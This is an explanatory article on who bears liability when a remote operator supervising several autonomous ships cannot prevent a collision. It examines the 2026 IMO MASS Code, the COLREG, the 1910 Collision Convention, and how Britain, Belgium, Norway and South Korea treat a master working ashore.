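# Liability for collisions when one remote operator supervises several autonomous ships

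## How ships are supervised from shore and how collision liability works

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can, to varying degrees, operate without human interaction. Some sail with a reduced crew and a few with nobody aboard. Operators on land supervise them from a remote operations centre (ROC). Because the ships do some or all of their own navigation, one operator may supervise several at once.

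Collision liability is the part of maritime law that determines who pays when ships collide. It developed for ships with a master and a watch officer on the bridge, and in most countries it requires that somebody was at fault. Fault is hard to assign when navigation software steers a ship into danger while the person responsible for that ship is ashore and busy with another one. The parties who might be liable are the master ashore, the company that runs the ships, the shipowner (with or without fault) and the software maker.

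In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the MASS Code, a non-mandatory safety code for autonomous ships. It took effect on 1 July 2026. Crewless and remotely operated ships were then still few, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, but a growing number were going through successful trials.

### Inside a remote operations centre

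Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a remote operations centre (ROC) is a location away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions. A remote operator is a qualified person, employed or otherwise engaged, who operates those functions from an ROC. An autonomous navigation system can navigate the ship without human intervention under specified conditions, and overriding it means taking control from it. The term "remote operator" therefore covers both someone who steers one ship from a distance and someone who supervises ships that steer themselves.

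Seafar, an Antwerp company, runs inland vessels from shore. According to *Völlig losgelöst* (2026), an article in the German shipping magazine SUT, each of its workstations connects to one ship. The operator has a 360-degree view from ten to twelve high-resolution cameras, along with radar, an electronic chart and VHF radio. Laser sensors at the bow and stern detect obstacles in the dark. The operator controls the rudder, main engine and bow thruster directly, through commands sent over the mobile phone network. The chemical tanker *Walcheren* has a one-year test permit for remote steering on waterways east of Antwerp. According to HGK (2026), the parent group of the tanker's operator, the remote operator steers for four hours while a sailor keeps watch in the wheelhouse and the skipper rests. Throughout that time, the remote operator handles only this ship.

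A supervisor normally sees much less of each ship. SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* describes a system that the Norwegian research institute is developing with the equipment maker Kongsberg Maritime in the SEAMLESS project. While all is well, the screens show only the most critical information about each ship, so one crew can watch several. If a ship runs into difficulty, an alert sounds and the screens rearrange to show the full picture of that ship. If several ships have trouble at the same time, responsibility passes to another crew ashore. The partners demonstrated this kind of fleet management in the Oslofjord in late May 2026.

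The handover to a second crew works only if one is free and somebody has noticed both problems. It also takes time, because the new crew has to work out what the ship is doing before it can help.

*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) discusses a risk assessment tool made for the European Maritime Safety Agency that distinguishes active from passive monitoring. An active monitor follows the ship's behaviour continuously, while a passive monitor relies on the system to call for attention. The tool also takes account of the operator's response time and workload when it rates how far an intervention from shore would reduce a risk. An operator supervising six ships can hardly monitor all of them actively, even if the job description requires it.

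### Who does this now

The most precise published figures come from Massterly, a joint venture of Kongsberg Maritime and the shipping group Wilhelmsen. Its Chief-to-Shore project, which began in November 2024, moves the chief engineer's job from the ship to the ROC. WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that the project was approved for one vessel in July 2025 and two per operator in October 2025, and that a trial with three began in February 2026. The trial covered the container ship *Yara Birkeland* and two vessels of the Norwegian grocery group ASKO, *Marit* and *Therese*. The technician ashore had alarms, camera feeds and drawings of each ship's layout, and Massterly wants to add "traffic light" displays that demand little attention.

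Those figures are for engineering work. Bridge teams stayed aboard, and the technician on the first three-ship shift said that dialogue with the crew made the arrangement work. SINTEF reported that the next goal is to move the navigator ashore, followed by the captain. A Massterly slide deck outlines the later arrangement, in which the officer of the watch is the "operator" and the master, who keeps ultimate responsibility for the ship's safety, is the "supervisor".

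Fully uncrewed vessels, mostly small ones, already work offshore. Reach Remote 1 is a 24-metre craft for mapping and inspecting the seabed, and Kongsberg announced that Massterly would control it from an ROC in Horten, Norway. Fenstad (2026) reported in *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord* that by May 2026 the first two Reach Remote vessels were sailing in the North Sea and in Australian waters. A vice-president of the business told Fenstad that it had to convince the authorities its control was at least as good as on a crewed ship.

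Ocean Infinity, a marine survey company, has a small onshore team that oversees several uncrewed vessels doing coastal surveillance in the Middle East and intervenes when required, according to Haagensen (2026), in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*. Haagensen, one of the company's presidents, gives no ratio of ships to people. He says such oversight works only if data flows, processes and decision-making can support the level of awareness it requires.

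Seafar has fitted its equipment to more than 55 vessels and logged over 25,000 operating hours, according to the slides *Beyond Technology Scaling remote operations* (Kia, 2026). Kia, who manages research projects at Seafar, lists a move from single-vessel to multi-vessel work among the changes facing operators and "unclear liability models" among the regulatory obstacles.

Japan has the largest programme for ordinary merchant ships. MEGURI 2040, which The Nippon Foundation finances, aims to make half of the country's coastal fleet crewless by 2040. By 25 March 2026, four vessels had passed their official inspections, according to The Nippon Foundation (2026): the passenger ferry *Olympia Dream Seto*, the container ships *Genbu* and *Mikage*, and *Hokuren Maru No. 2*, which carries wheeled cargo. All four have since entered commercial service. Two ROCs support them, a fixed one in Nishinomiya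 and a mobile one in a cargo trailer. The Nippon Foundation (2026) reported in an August update that both can support several autonomous ships at once, but did not report how many ships each person there watches.

The Japanese ships still carry crew. In NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program* (2026), project director Satoru Kuwahara says the system can run a vessel without crew aboard when conditions permit, but was not built to run that way all year round. The bridge is meant to be unmanned, with crew elsewhere on the ship who step in when traffic is heavy and the risk of collision is high, or when the system becomes unstable.

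The highest published ratio in these operations is three ships to one person, and that person monitors engines. A single navigator responsible for six ships would far exceed it. Owners still have a financial reason to move toward such ratios, because an operator who can watch only one ship saves them little more than the cost of accommodation on board.

### Route planning, collision avoidance and the COLREG

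Route planning and collision avoidance are separate tasks, and on an autonomous ship they may happen in different places. A route plan, prepared before departure, takes the ship from berth to berth clear of shallows, restricted areas and bad weather. In MEGURI 2040, the fixed ROC can prepare this plan. Collision avoidance happens under way and concerns other vessels, most of which the planner could not have foreseen. The autonomous navigation system that NYK chose for a new car carrier identifies surrounding traffic with image recognition and radar analysis, then calculates and carries out an avoidance manoeuvre. A crew supervises the system and can switch to manual control immediately.

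The two tasks overlap when the software changes the route to avoid an obstacle. The new track may avoid every charted hazard but still lead towards another ship, and the operator's approval of the original plan does not cover it.

The COLREG, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, set the rules for meeting other vessels. They apply to every vessel, with or without people aboard, on the high seas and in connected waters that seagoing ships can use. Four of the rules matter most here.

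Rule 2 requires what sailors call good seamanship. It does not excuse a vessel, its owner, its master or its crew for neglecting the rules or any precaution that the ordinary practice of seamen or the special circumstances of the case may require. A ship may also have to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. Following the letter of the other rules is therefore not a complete defence.

Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times, by sight and hearing as well as by all other means that suit the conditions, so as to fully appraise the situation and the risk of collision. Cameras and radar can plainly help with this, but it is much less clear whether they can replace a person keeping watch on the bridge when the only person receiving their images is also receiving those from other ships.

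Under Rule 8, action to avoid a collision must be positive and taken in ample time, if the circumstances allow. A change of course or speed should be large enough for the other ship to notice it readily, by eye or on radar, and a series of small changes is bad practice. If more time is needed to assess the situation, the ship must slow down or stop. The rule sets no specific distances or times, so the navigator, and later perhaps a court, must judge what counts as ample time for a large, fast ship in fog.

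When two power-driven vessels meet head-on, Rule 14 also requires both to turn to starboard, so that they pass port side to port side.

### One operator, six ships

An example makes the competing views of liability easier to compare. One operator in an ROC watches six self-navigating ships, A to F. Ship B develops an engine fault, and the operator turns to deal with it. Meanwhile, the software on ship A changes its route, putting it on a head-on course with a crewed ship. Both ships are travelling at 15 knots. The alert for ship A sounds when they are two nautical miles apart, which leaves four minutes to impact if neither ship alters course or speed. Nobody aboard ship A can take over, and the ships collide.

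The operator had good reason to be looking at ship B, since a ship without propulsion can endanger others. The software may have malfunctioned, or it may have worked as intended in a situation its makers had not foreseen. The crewed ship's officers may share the blame, since their ship also had a duty to keep a look-out and turn to starboard.

### Who pays for the damage

The international rules for dividing the loss from a collision are in the Collision Convention, signed in Brussels on 23 September 1910 and published in FCDO's *International Conventions for the Unification of Certain Rules of Law* (1913), the official British edition. If one ship alone was at fault, that ship's side pays. If both were, each bears the loss in proportion to its fault, or equally if the court cannot establish the proportions. If the collision was an accident, or its cause remains in doubt, each side bears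 its own loss. The convention also abolished legal presumptions of fault, so a claimant has to show that a breach of the COLREG contributed to the collision.

Suppose the collision costs the crewed ship 10 million dollars and ship A 6 million, and a court puts three quarters of the fault on ship A. Ship A's owner then owes 7.5 million towards the crewed ship's loss, and the crewed ship's owner owes 1.5 million towards ship A's. Offsetting the two debts leaves ship A's owner with a single payment of 6 million.

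In most countries, a vessel's fault is shorthand for a person's negligence. A person is negligent when their conduct falls below the standard of care, which is what the law expects of a reasonable person in that role. The claimant normally has to prove both the negligence and that it caused the damage. On a conventional ship, a watch officer who leaves the bridge without a look-out is clearly negligent. The standard of care is in dispute for an operator who was supervising six ships and attending to one that had malfunctioned.

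Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for the faults of people acting on its behalf, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Comité Maritime International (2024), an association that works for uniform maritime law, calls this essential for claimants, because crew members rarely have the money to pay substantial compensation. It uses "shipowner" to mean whoever bears liability for the ship's operation, usually the company that runs it commercially, which need not own the vessel.

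Shipowners should remain liable for negligent navigation when the navigator works ashore. Comité Maritime International concluded that in most cases a remote operator can expect a status similar to that of a conventional master or watch officer, and that the shipowner would be vicariously liable for the operator's negligent navigation. The conclusion rests on general principles, and national laws differ on how far an owner is liable for people it does not employ directly. Still, it is the natural reading, because otherwise an owner could escape liability for bad steering by hiring another company to steer the ship.

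Vicarious liability requires fault by someone the shipowner answers for. In the six-ship example, if the operator and everyone else the owner answers for behaved reasonably, a fault-based system may not hold the owner liable. The owner of the crewed ship could then be left with the share of the loss that ship A's side would otherwise have paid. International conventions impose strict liability, which needs no proof of fault, on shipowners for some kinds of harm, such as oil pollution and the cost of removing wrecks, but not for ordinary damage to another ship.

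Limitation of liability lets a liable shipowner cap the total payment for an incident, usually at a sum based on the ship's tonnage, under a 1976 convention and its later amendments. The cap does not change who was at fault. If the cap for ship A were 4 million dollars and there were no other claims, its owner would pay 4 million of the 6 million due, and the crewed ship's owner would bear the remaining 2 million. Not everyone involved in an autonomous ship has this right, which affects whom a claimant would prefer to sue.

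### Compensation and personal responsibility

In practice, the shipowner and its insurers pay most of the compensation for a collision. The master or crew member who made the mistake may also be personally subject to civil, criminal or administrative liability, as Comité Maritime International notes. A prosecutor may bring charges, and a maritime authority may suspend the certificate that allows the person to work.

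The legal tests differ as well. A civil court dividing the loss asks how far each ship's fault contributed to the collision. A criminal court asks whether the operator committed an offence, generally on a higher standard of proof. In many countries, ordinary carelessness is not enough for the more serious charges. A disciplinary body mainly considers whether the operator is fit to keep the certificate. The owner of ship A could therefore owe millions for a collision even if nobody prosecutes the operator. The insurers could also settle the claim within months while the operator is still waiting to hear about a criminal charge.

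## What the 2026 MASS Code asks of the master and the remote operator

The MASS Code describes what the master and the remote operator should be able to do while software is navigating the ship. It has no rules on who pays for a collision, but anyone arguing about whether the master or the operator was careless is likely to cite it.

### Status and timetable

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code at its 111th session as resolution MSC.595(111). The Code is voluntary, so its provisions use "should" rather than "shall". It covers cargo ships that fall under chapter I of SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, and the remote operations centres (ROCs) that operate them. It applies to a ship only if the flag State's maritime authority (the Administration) considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient for that ship.

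Many of the vessels now in service fall outside the Code. Chapter I of SOLAS covers international voyages and generally exempts cargo ships under 500 gross tonnage. The Japanese ferry *Olympia Dream Seto* is excluded because it carries passengers, the 24-metre *Reach Remote 1* because it is too small, and *Yara Birkeland* because it sails between Norwegian ports. The resolution invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable, and a flag State may also apply it to domestic traffic.

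Where an Administration uses the Code, the ship carries a MASS Safety Certificate, and the remote operations centre (ROC) needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. Although the Code is voluntary, the Administration can attach binding conditions to its approval for a particular ship. The standard throughout is the level of safety that people expect of a conventional ship.

IMO wrote the Code with a mandatory version in mind, which it plans to develop in 2028, adopt by 1 July 2030 and bring into force on 1 January 2032. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, several delegations thought this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The committee's working group on autonomous ships conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, accepting that it might have to revisit the date.

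Before then, IMO wants an "experience-building phase" to gather evidence on how the Code works in practice. The working group ran out of time in May to discuss a framework for this phase, so the committee asked for proposals for its next session, scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026 in IMO's circular letter *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). The phase still had no framework in early December.

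The draft tasks for the December session include a template for reports and a specification for the database that will hold them, but they do not mention the number of ships per operator. In May, IMO's committee noted calls for the experience-building phase to consider the competence of masters and remote operators, and the roles of the master and the remote operations centre (ROC). If the template leaves out the number of ships per operator, IMO could draft the mandatory version with little evidence on which ratios are safe.

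### The master's duties

Under the Code, every ship has one human master, whatever its mode of operation. The master may be on board or at an ROC, is responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times, and should have the means to intervene when necessary. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at a time. A master who takes over at an ROC should first have enough time to establish situational awareness, which IMO defines as perceiving the ship's surroundings and condition, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next.

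Under the Code, the master should be on board whenever anyone else is, with no exception for a visiting technician or a sailor who has no part in navigation. A master can therefore command several ships from shore only if no one is aboard any of them. The rule would keep masters aboard the Norwegian and Japanese ships that still carry crew, if their flag States applied the Code to them. It would not stop a remote operator from watching several crewed ships, each with a master who could step in.

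The Code assigns some tasks specifically to the master. The master should receive alerts at all times. The autonomous navigation system should not be able to use or modify a voyage plan until the master has approved it and verified that it is correct. The system should also alert the master when circumstances call for a departure from the plan. When people are in distress at sea, the master must comply with the SOLAS duty to assist them, using a plan specific to that ship. These are ordinary duties on a single ship, but a master of six ships has to check six voyage plans and every change to them.

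Whether the approval rule applies to ship A in the six-ship example depends on what the software did. If it rewrote the voyage plan, the master should have approved the change first, and a system that could proceed without approval did not work as it should. If it made a temporary manoeuvre to avoid an obstacle, the collision avoidance provisions apply instead. They call for timely action in accordance with the COLREG and contain no approval step. This makes sense because a ship that had to wait for permission to turn might turn too late.

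The Code allows a ship to deviate from its route within predefined limits, but it does not define when an avoiding manoeuvre becomes a new plan. If a manufacturer treated most route changes as manoeuvres, the master would receive many fewer requests for approval, but would also lose the prompt most likely to make them look at ship A. The software fell short however the route change is classified, because an action to avoid one collision should not create an intolerable risk to another ship.

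### The remote operator's duties

Under the MASS Code, a remote operator should be qualified to at least the standard of the STCW Convention, the 1978 treaty on seafarers' training, certification and watchkeeping, and should have extra training in remote work. A flag State's Administration may also treat the remote operations centre (ROC) as a place directly associated with the ship's bridge, so that the treaty's watchkeeping rules can apply ashore. Because this is optional, two flag States could decide differently for two ships supervised by the same operator.

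The operator should be able to understand what the system reports, supervise it, verify its decisions "as appropriate" and override it if required. Under paragraph 8.7.2, the operators responsible for a ship should also "always be able and prepared to take over" its autonomous functions without putting the task at risk, because the ship's ability to operate without people has limits.

Under paragraph 8.7.4, operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness, assume responsibility and take control. The paragraph does not identify who should provide the time and information. It refers to a software provision that assigns part of this task to developers, who should design the software so that operators receive accurate and timely information and can take over quickly enough to minimise risk. The time operators have also depends on how many ships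 the company assigns to each of them, and on what the Administration accepts.

The Code also sets a standard for override equipment, which should be simple to use, be independent of the systems it overrides, and let a person take control immediately. An operator who uses it may control the rudder within seconds but still know nothing about the ship ahead. Takeover time, which runs from the alert until the person understands the situation and has effective control, will therefore nearly always be longer than the override itself.

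### Provisions for several ships

An ROC that operates several ships needs a separate minimum safe manning document for each one, in which an Administration lists the people the ship needs to operate safely. The ROC should also have a MASS ROC Master Plan, which covers watchkeeping and other tasks for all the ships together. ("Master" here does not refer to the ship's master.) Every Administration that issued one of the manning documents must approve the plan. If ships A to F sailed under three flags, the ROC would hold six manning documents and one plan with three approvals.

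The plan matters because each manning document covers only one ship. Each of the six documents could require one remote operator on watch, and the Code does not specify whether the same person may fill all six places. An Administration that looked only at its own ship would see a full watch. The plan should reveal the double counting if it shows how many ships each person watches at once.

Under the Code, the company should repeat the relevant part of the risk assessment when a change affects the concept of operations, the document that describes the ship's characteristics and how people and systems will run it. The Code gives the example of an ROC whose operators have approval to control one ship. If a second ship is added, it "may be necessary to review the approval assumptions", and the Administration may decide how much work the review needs. The example implies that a second ship can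 change the operator's job, but it gives no guidance on whether adding a sixth ship should count for more than adding a second.

A workstation that shows alerts for several ships should be able to sort them by ship and pass the alerts for a chosen ship to another workstation. In the example, the operator could keep ship B and send ship A to a colleague. But the provision concerns equipment and does not require anyone to be at the other workstation. A colleague who takes over the watch on ship A should also have sufficient time to establish situational awareness first, which would use part of the same four minutes.

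Under the Code, abnormal situations that concern more than one ship should rank as alarms. In the bridge-alert standard on which the Code builds, an alarm signals a condition that needs immediate attention and action, and only an emergency alarm ranks higher. The Code's wording fits a single event that affects several ships, such as the loss of a shared communications link. It fits less well with unrelated problems, such as an engine fault on ship B and a new course for ship A, because each concerns only one ship.

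The collision warning from ship A would probably be an alarm in its own right, but the operator might not get a signal that two ships now need the same person. An ROC could read the provision broadly and design its system to raise an alarm whenever that happens, which would serve the provision's purpose better than the literal reading.

Under the Code, "dedicated human operators, including the master" should be able to take control of the ship during an emergency until it is over. If "dedicated" means free of other duties, a master of six ships cannot comply without giving up their duties on the other five. The word may instead mean only that the company has named these people in advance, which is easier to satisfy but gives the other five ships less protection. Ship B's engine fault is not necessarily an emergency, but it could become one if the ship drifted towards rocks.

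### No maximum number of ships

Under the Code, a ship should have only one master at a time, but the chapters, certificate forms and two annexes set no maximum number of ships per master or per operator.

The annexes touch on workload. Annex 1, on the approval process, calls for a summary of how people and machines divide the tasks in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. The summary should make it possible to evaluate the operators' expected workload, and whoever sets the manning level should take it into account. The record that accompanies an ROC's certificate has a space for operational limitations, and its examples include the human element and the number of control stations. An Administration could write "no more than three ships per operator" there. The limit of "X" ships within six nautical miles suggested in Annex 2 applies to the surrounding traffic, not to the ships an operator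 supervises.

There is a good argument for leaving a limit on ships per operator out of the Code. Three ships in mid-ocean may demand less of an operator than one in the Dover Strait, so a single limit would be too strict in one place or too lax in the other. Under a more general safeguard in the Code, nobody should give a remote operator a task that the characteristics of the remote operations centre or the ship prevent the operator from carrying out safely and effectively from shore. An Administration could refuse to let one operator supervise six ships on that ground, or because the company has not shown that the arrangement is as safe as a conventional ship with its own watch officer.

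The Code gives Administrations no common method for deciding when an operator's workload is too heavy. One Administration may allow six ships per operator and another only two, and shipowners can choose their flag. After a collision, a company with approval for six would present that approval as evidence that its staffing was reasonable, though a court would decide how much weight to give it.

### The debate at IMO

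IMO's committees for safety, legal matters and the facilitation of maritime traffic had a joint working group on autonomous ships. According to IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024), the group agreed at its second session, in April 2023, that every such ship should have a human master with the means to intervene, and that the master might not need to be on board. The Code now contains both points.

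At the third session, in May 2024, one delegation argued that a master cannot delegate the overriding authority and responsibility for the ship's safety, and that the existing code on safety management implies a master on board. It wanted clear conditions for any transfer of responsibility to a master ashore, because such transfers could undermine the existing rules. Another view was that a master at an ROC can still perform the role, and delegate tasks as necessary, as long as there are back-up plans and a sufficient connection. The group agreed that the master cannot delegate overriding responsibility and authority but can delegate certain tasks and functions.

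That distinction makes it conceivable for one master to command several ships, because the master could leave the watch to remote operators instead of carrying out every task in person. But the group's 2024 report records no discussion of how many ships one master may have. It does record a related concern about one ship having several masters. Frequent changes of master at an ROC, as watches rotate, might make it hard for each master to fulfil the responsibility, although ferries commonly work this way. The group then concluded that it had no further work to do and recommended meeting again only if one of the three committees asked.

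IMO also did not settle which tasks a master may delegate. At the joint group's request, the secretariat had compiled a list of treaty provisions on the master to help identify them. Another working group, which prepared the draft Code for the May 2026 session, then decided that the Code did not need separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks "at this stage", and IMO's safety committee agreed. The committee's report refers to that group's paper but does not explain the decision. Masters have long left the watch to their officers, and IMO delegations may have assumed that the practice would carry over to autonomous ships, although a conventional master delegates on only one ship and is usually a short walk from the bridge.

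The omission could cause trouble in an ordinary situation. Suppose ship A's software requests approval for a new voyage plan while the master is dealing with ship B. The Code assigns the approval to the master and has no provision on whether a remote operator may give it instead. If the operator approves the plan and it proves unsafe, the master and the operator can each argue that the other was responsible for the decision.

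### Whether one operator can comply

It is fair to expect the operator of one ship to be always prepared, because an operator who gets the promised ample time can take over. This reasoning does not hold in the six-ship example.

"Always be able and prepared to take over" probably means that the operator must be able to take over any one of the six ships at any time. Requiring the operator to be able to take over all six at once would rule out supervising several ships, which cannot be the intention because the Code has provisions for ROCs that do so. Even on the less demanding reading, an operator working on ship B is prepared to take over ship A only if the work on ship B can wait.

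When a ship can no longer stay within its approved operating limits, it should enter a fallback state, such as lying at anchor, that does not create an intolerable risk. An operator could reasonably leave ship B for five minutes if it were drifting in open water, but not if it were drifting into a shipping lane. Ship A might not enter a fallback state at all, because in good weather and with all its equipment working, it could be within its operating limits and still be on a collision course.

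Even if ship B can wait, the operator has little time. Suppose the operator spends one of the four minutes leaving ship B safely and two more working out what is happening around ship A. Ship A and the crewed ship are then half a mile apart, one minute from impact. The operator can still override the software, but a minute would not ordinarily be considered ample time, and it is too late for the early and substantial action that Rule 8 of the COLREG calls for.

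The operator in the example could therefore have been ready for ship A only if somebody else had arranged more time. An alert at six miles instead of two would have given the operator twelve minutes. A second operator could have taken over ship B when its engine failed, or the software on ship A could have slowed the ship when nobody acknowledged the alert within thirty seconds. All three measures depend on decisions that the software's designers, the company and the Administration make before the watch begins.

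The operator could still be at fault, for example for silencing ship A's alert without reading it or for not calling a colleague who was free. It is harder to blame the operator for agreeing to watch six ships, because the Code gives operators no express right to refuse an assignment, and an operator whose ROC holds valid certificates for all six would have few grounds for refusing.

The example also leaves open who the master is. If the operator is the master of all six ships, every duty described here falls on one person. If the master is someone else at the ROC, that person should also have received ship A's alert and had the same four minutes to act. But a second person helps only if they are watching a different ship, and an engine failure on ship B could easily draw both people's attention.

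## The view that a master ashore should answer like a master on board

The six-ship example did not specify who the master is. If it is the operator ashore, one view is that they should answer for the collision just as a master on ship A's bridge would. A court would hold them to the standard of care of a competent master. The shipowner would still pay most of the compensation, so the view matters most for the master, who could be prosecuted or lose their certificate.

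### The case for one accountable person

Somebody on a ship has to have final authority. When a ship is closing on another at 15 knots, there is no time for a watchkeeper, a fleet manager and a software engineer to agree on a turn. If all three shared the responsibility, each might assume that another was dealing with the danger. Pilots, coastguards and the crews of other ships also need to know who can make decisions for the ship.

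The MASS Code's rule of one human master per ship fits this reasoning. According to *Regulatory Approach to Remote Operator and Remote Operations Center* (Vio and Pepłowska-Dąbrowska, 2024), IMO's joint working group regarded that master as always in command, even when not directly controlling the ship.

A master has never had to steer a ship to be in command of it. A conventional master who leaves the watch to an officer still answers for the orders that officer is following. On this reasoning, an operator who was busy with ship B when ship A changed course was in the same position as a master who is off watch. The comparison is imperfect because a sleeping master has left an officer watching the ship, while in the example only software was monitoring ship A.

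Supporters also argue that moving the job ashore does not change it. The Korean article *자율운항선박의 통제원리로서의 선원의 상무* argues that remotely operated and fully autonomous ships should both meet the standard of the ordinary practice of seamen, and that amending maritime law would suit them better than a special act. A shared standard is also practical, because the officers of a crewed ship cannot tell where the other ship's master is sitting and need to be able to expect the same conduct either way. A lower standard ashore would also let an owner reduce its legal exposure by moving the master ashore.

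Personal duty is also supposed to keep operators attentive. Insurers pay the compensation, so a damages claim does little to keep an individual alert. The threat of losing a certificate is more personal and may well influence choices, such as whether to silence an alarm without reading it, but it cannot increase the number of ships a person can follow at once. Fear of punishment may also stop operators from reporting the near misses that would show the company that six ships are too many.

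### Article 94 and the definition of a master

The legal basis for this view is article 94 of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which requires a flag State to exercise effective jurisdiction and control over its ships and to ensure that each is in the charge of a suitably qualified master. The article does not expressly require the master to be on board, although ships were run only that way when it was drafted.

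The Comité Maritime International (CMI) asked maritime lawyers in several countries how their law would treat unmanned ships. The Belgian reply, CMI (2018), found such ships hard to reconcile with the text of article 94 but not with its purpose, as long as they are at least as safe as crewed ones. Amending the treaty would be slow, so the reply suggested relying instead on the generally accepted international regulations and practices that the article requires flag States to follow. A mandatory MASS Code could eventually provide such regulations.

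Article 94 does not settle whether one person may be master of six ships. Each ship needs "a master", and one person could in theory fill that role for all six. But the article also requires a crew appropriate in numbers to the ship's type, size and equipment. A flag State would find that crewing requirement harder to meet if it let one person be both master and sole watchkeeper of six ships in busy waters.

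National law determines who counts as the master. In the United Kingdom, section 313 of the Merchant Shipping Act 1995 defines a master as a person, other than a pilot, who has command of a ship. Soyer, Tettenborn and Leloudas, in *Remote Controlled and Autonomous Shipping*, think this would cover a remote controller with full command. Belgium's 1972 ship safety act defined the master as anyone charged with control of a vessel or actually in control of it. The Belgian reply concluded that a controller ashore who held all the certificates of a seagoing master could qualify. Neither a programmer who only entered the route before departure nor someone responsible only on paper would qualify.

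These definitions could give different answers for ship A. The operator fits the first half of the Belgian definition because the company had charged them with control of all six ships. They do not fit the second half, because software was steering ship A while they were looking at ship B. Under the British definition, the operator's lawyer could argue that the operator did not have full command of ship A because they had not looked at it for ten minutes. A court would probably reject that argument, since a conventional master does not lose command by leaving the bridge.

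Jokiranta's Finnish master's thesis, *The Shipmaster in Remote & Autonomous Operations* (2019), concluded that the legal status of a shipmaster can reasonably apply to the chief operator of a control centre. The main difficulties it found were the master's absence from the ship and the requirement of good seamanship. It advised companies to provide enough supervision while a ship navigates itself. Jokiranta wrote the thesis at Kongsberg Maritime, which sells the equipment, so the advice comes from within the industry rather than from an outsider hostile to the technology.

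The watchkeeping rules raise a similar problem, because the STCW Convention requires officers in charge of a navigational watch to be physically present on the bridge or in a directly associated location. Soyer and colleagues thought it very doubtful that a control centre would count as a bridge. The Belgian reply was that it could, because the convention does not explicitly require the bridge to be on the ship. The MASS Code now lets each flag State adopt the Belgian reading.

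### How four countries treat the remote master

Britain's legal definition of a master can cover someone ashore more easily than its criminal penalties can. Under section 58 of the 1995 Act, a master whose neglect of duty causes serious damage to another ship can go to prison for up to two years, but the offence covers only conduct "while on board his ship or in its immediate vicinity". Soyer and colleagues built their study around a ship sailing from Hull to Plymouth under the control of a centre in Swansea. For most of that voyage, a master working in Swansea would seem to be outside the section.

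The 1996 regulations that apply the COLREG in British law have no such limit. They make the owner, the master and anyone else responsible for the vessel's conduct at the time liable for a breach, and the maximum prison sentence is also two years. A defendant who took all reasonable precautions has a defence. An operator could argue that calling for help with ship B was such a precaution, but would find it harder to argue the same about accepting six ships. The 1995 Act sets no limit on how many ships one person may command.

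Under a Belgian royal decree of June 2021, anyone who wants to operate an unmanned ship of any flag in Belgian waters needs a permit from the responsible minister. The applicant is the person who assumes responsibility for the ship, and may be a company, according to DG Shipping's *(Semi-)autonomous ships*. A trial permit lasts at most three months, and every trial or mission ends with a report summarising the necessary human interventions. If the authorities find a serious threat to safety, they issue no new permit. This sanction falls on the permit holder and affects the remote operator only indirectly, although general criminal law still applies.

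Inland vessels in Flanders fall under a decree of the Flemish Government (2026), which requires an owner who wants an exemption from the crew rules to declare on honour that the roles and responsibilities for each navigation task are defined in all circumstances, and to prove that the vessel has liability insurance. The inspection body can set conditions for the remote operators' qualifications on the vessel's certificate, and can withdraw the exemption after an incident. The decree sets no maximum number of vessels per operator. Belga's *Flanders continues testing crewless ships* reports that a single shore operator can monitor and control the vessels, although each workstation at Seafar, which runs them, connects to only one vessel.

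The Flemish declaration could be useful after a collision. If the file assigned collision avoidance on every vessel to the same person at all times, it would be evidence about the owner's planning as much as the operator's conduct.

Norway approves projects one at a time. Slides from the Norwegian Maritime Authority describe approval through an "alternative design" process and special test areas (Bua, 2023). *Reach Remote 1 USV Cleared for Fully Remote Operations* (Offshore Engineer, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the authority permitted *Reach Remote 1* to work entirely by remote control without a support vessel. This was the first such approval for an uncrewed vessel of that size carrying a heavy-duty underwater robot. Under such a system, the number of ships per master depends on what the authority accepts in each project.

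South Korea's statute on autonomous ships took effect in January 2025. According to the legal directory Chambers, it sets standards for technology, certification, safety and testing and provides for liability. Chambers also noted that insurers still had no specialised products for these ships. A company needs a designated sea area and approval to operate before it can use the Act's exemptions. Debate about people ashore has continued since the Act, and in July 2025 the Korea Maritime Institute was still proposing a definition and legal status for remotely operated ships, according to Asia Business Daily's *KMI Releases Study on Institutional Improvement Measures for Remote Operation of Ships*. Korean researchers are still calling for standards for remote operators' training and qualifications.

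General criminal law fills some of the gaps in both countries. Norway's penal code punishes negligent killing with up to six years in prison, and South Korea's criminal act punishes causing death or injury through occupational negligence with up to five years. A prosecutor would not need to show that the accused was a master or on board. But these offences require a death or injury, so they would not apply if the collision with ship A damaged only property.

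### When the control centre is in another country

Suppose ship A flies the flag of Malta and a Polish operator commands it from an ROC in Belgium. Malta has the duty under article 94 to control the ship, but the person in command is outside Maltese territory.

Halog and Margat (2025), in *Exercising Flag State Jurisdiction over Land-Based Remote Operation Centres*, argue that article 94 does not apply to a master ashore. The article is in the part of UNCLOS on the high seas, which article 86 confines to areas of sea. Other articles extend some of that part's rules to coastal waters, but none extends them to land. A remote operation centre cannot be a ship, because it does not move. In their view, its staff are not "crew" either, because they think a convention on the law of the sea uses that word for people serving on a seagoing ship.

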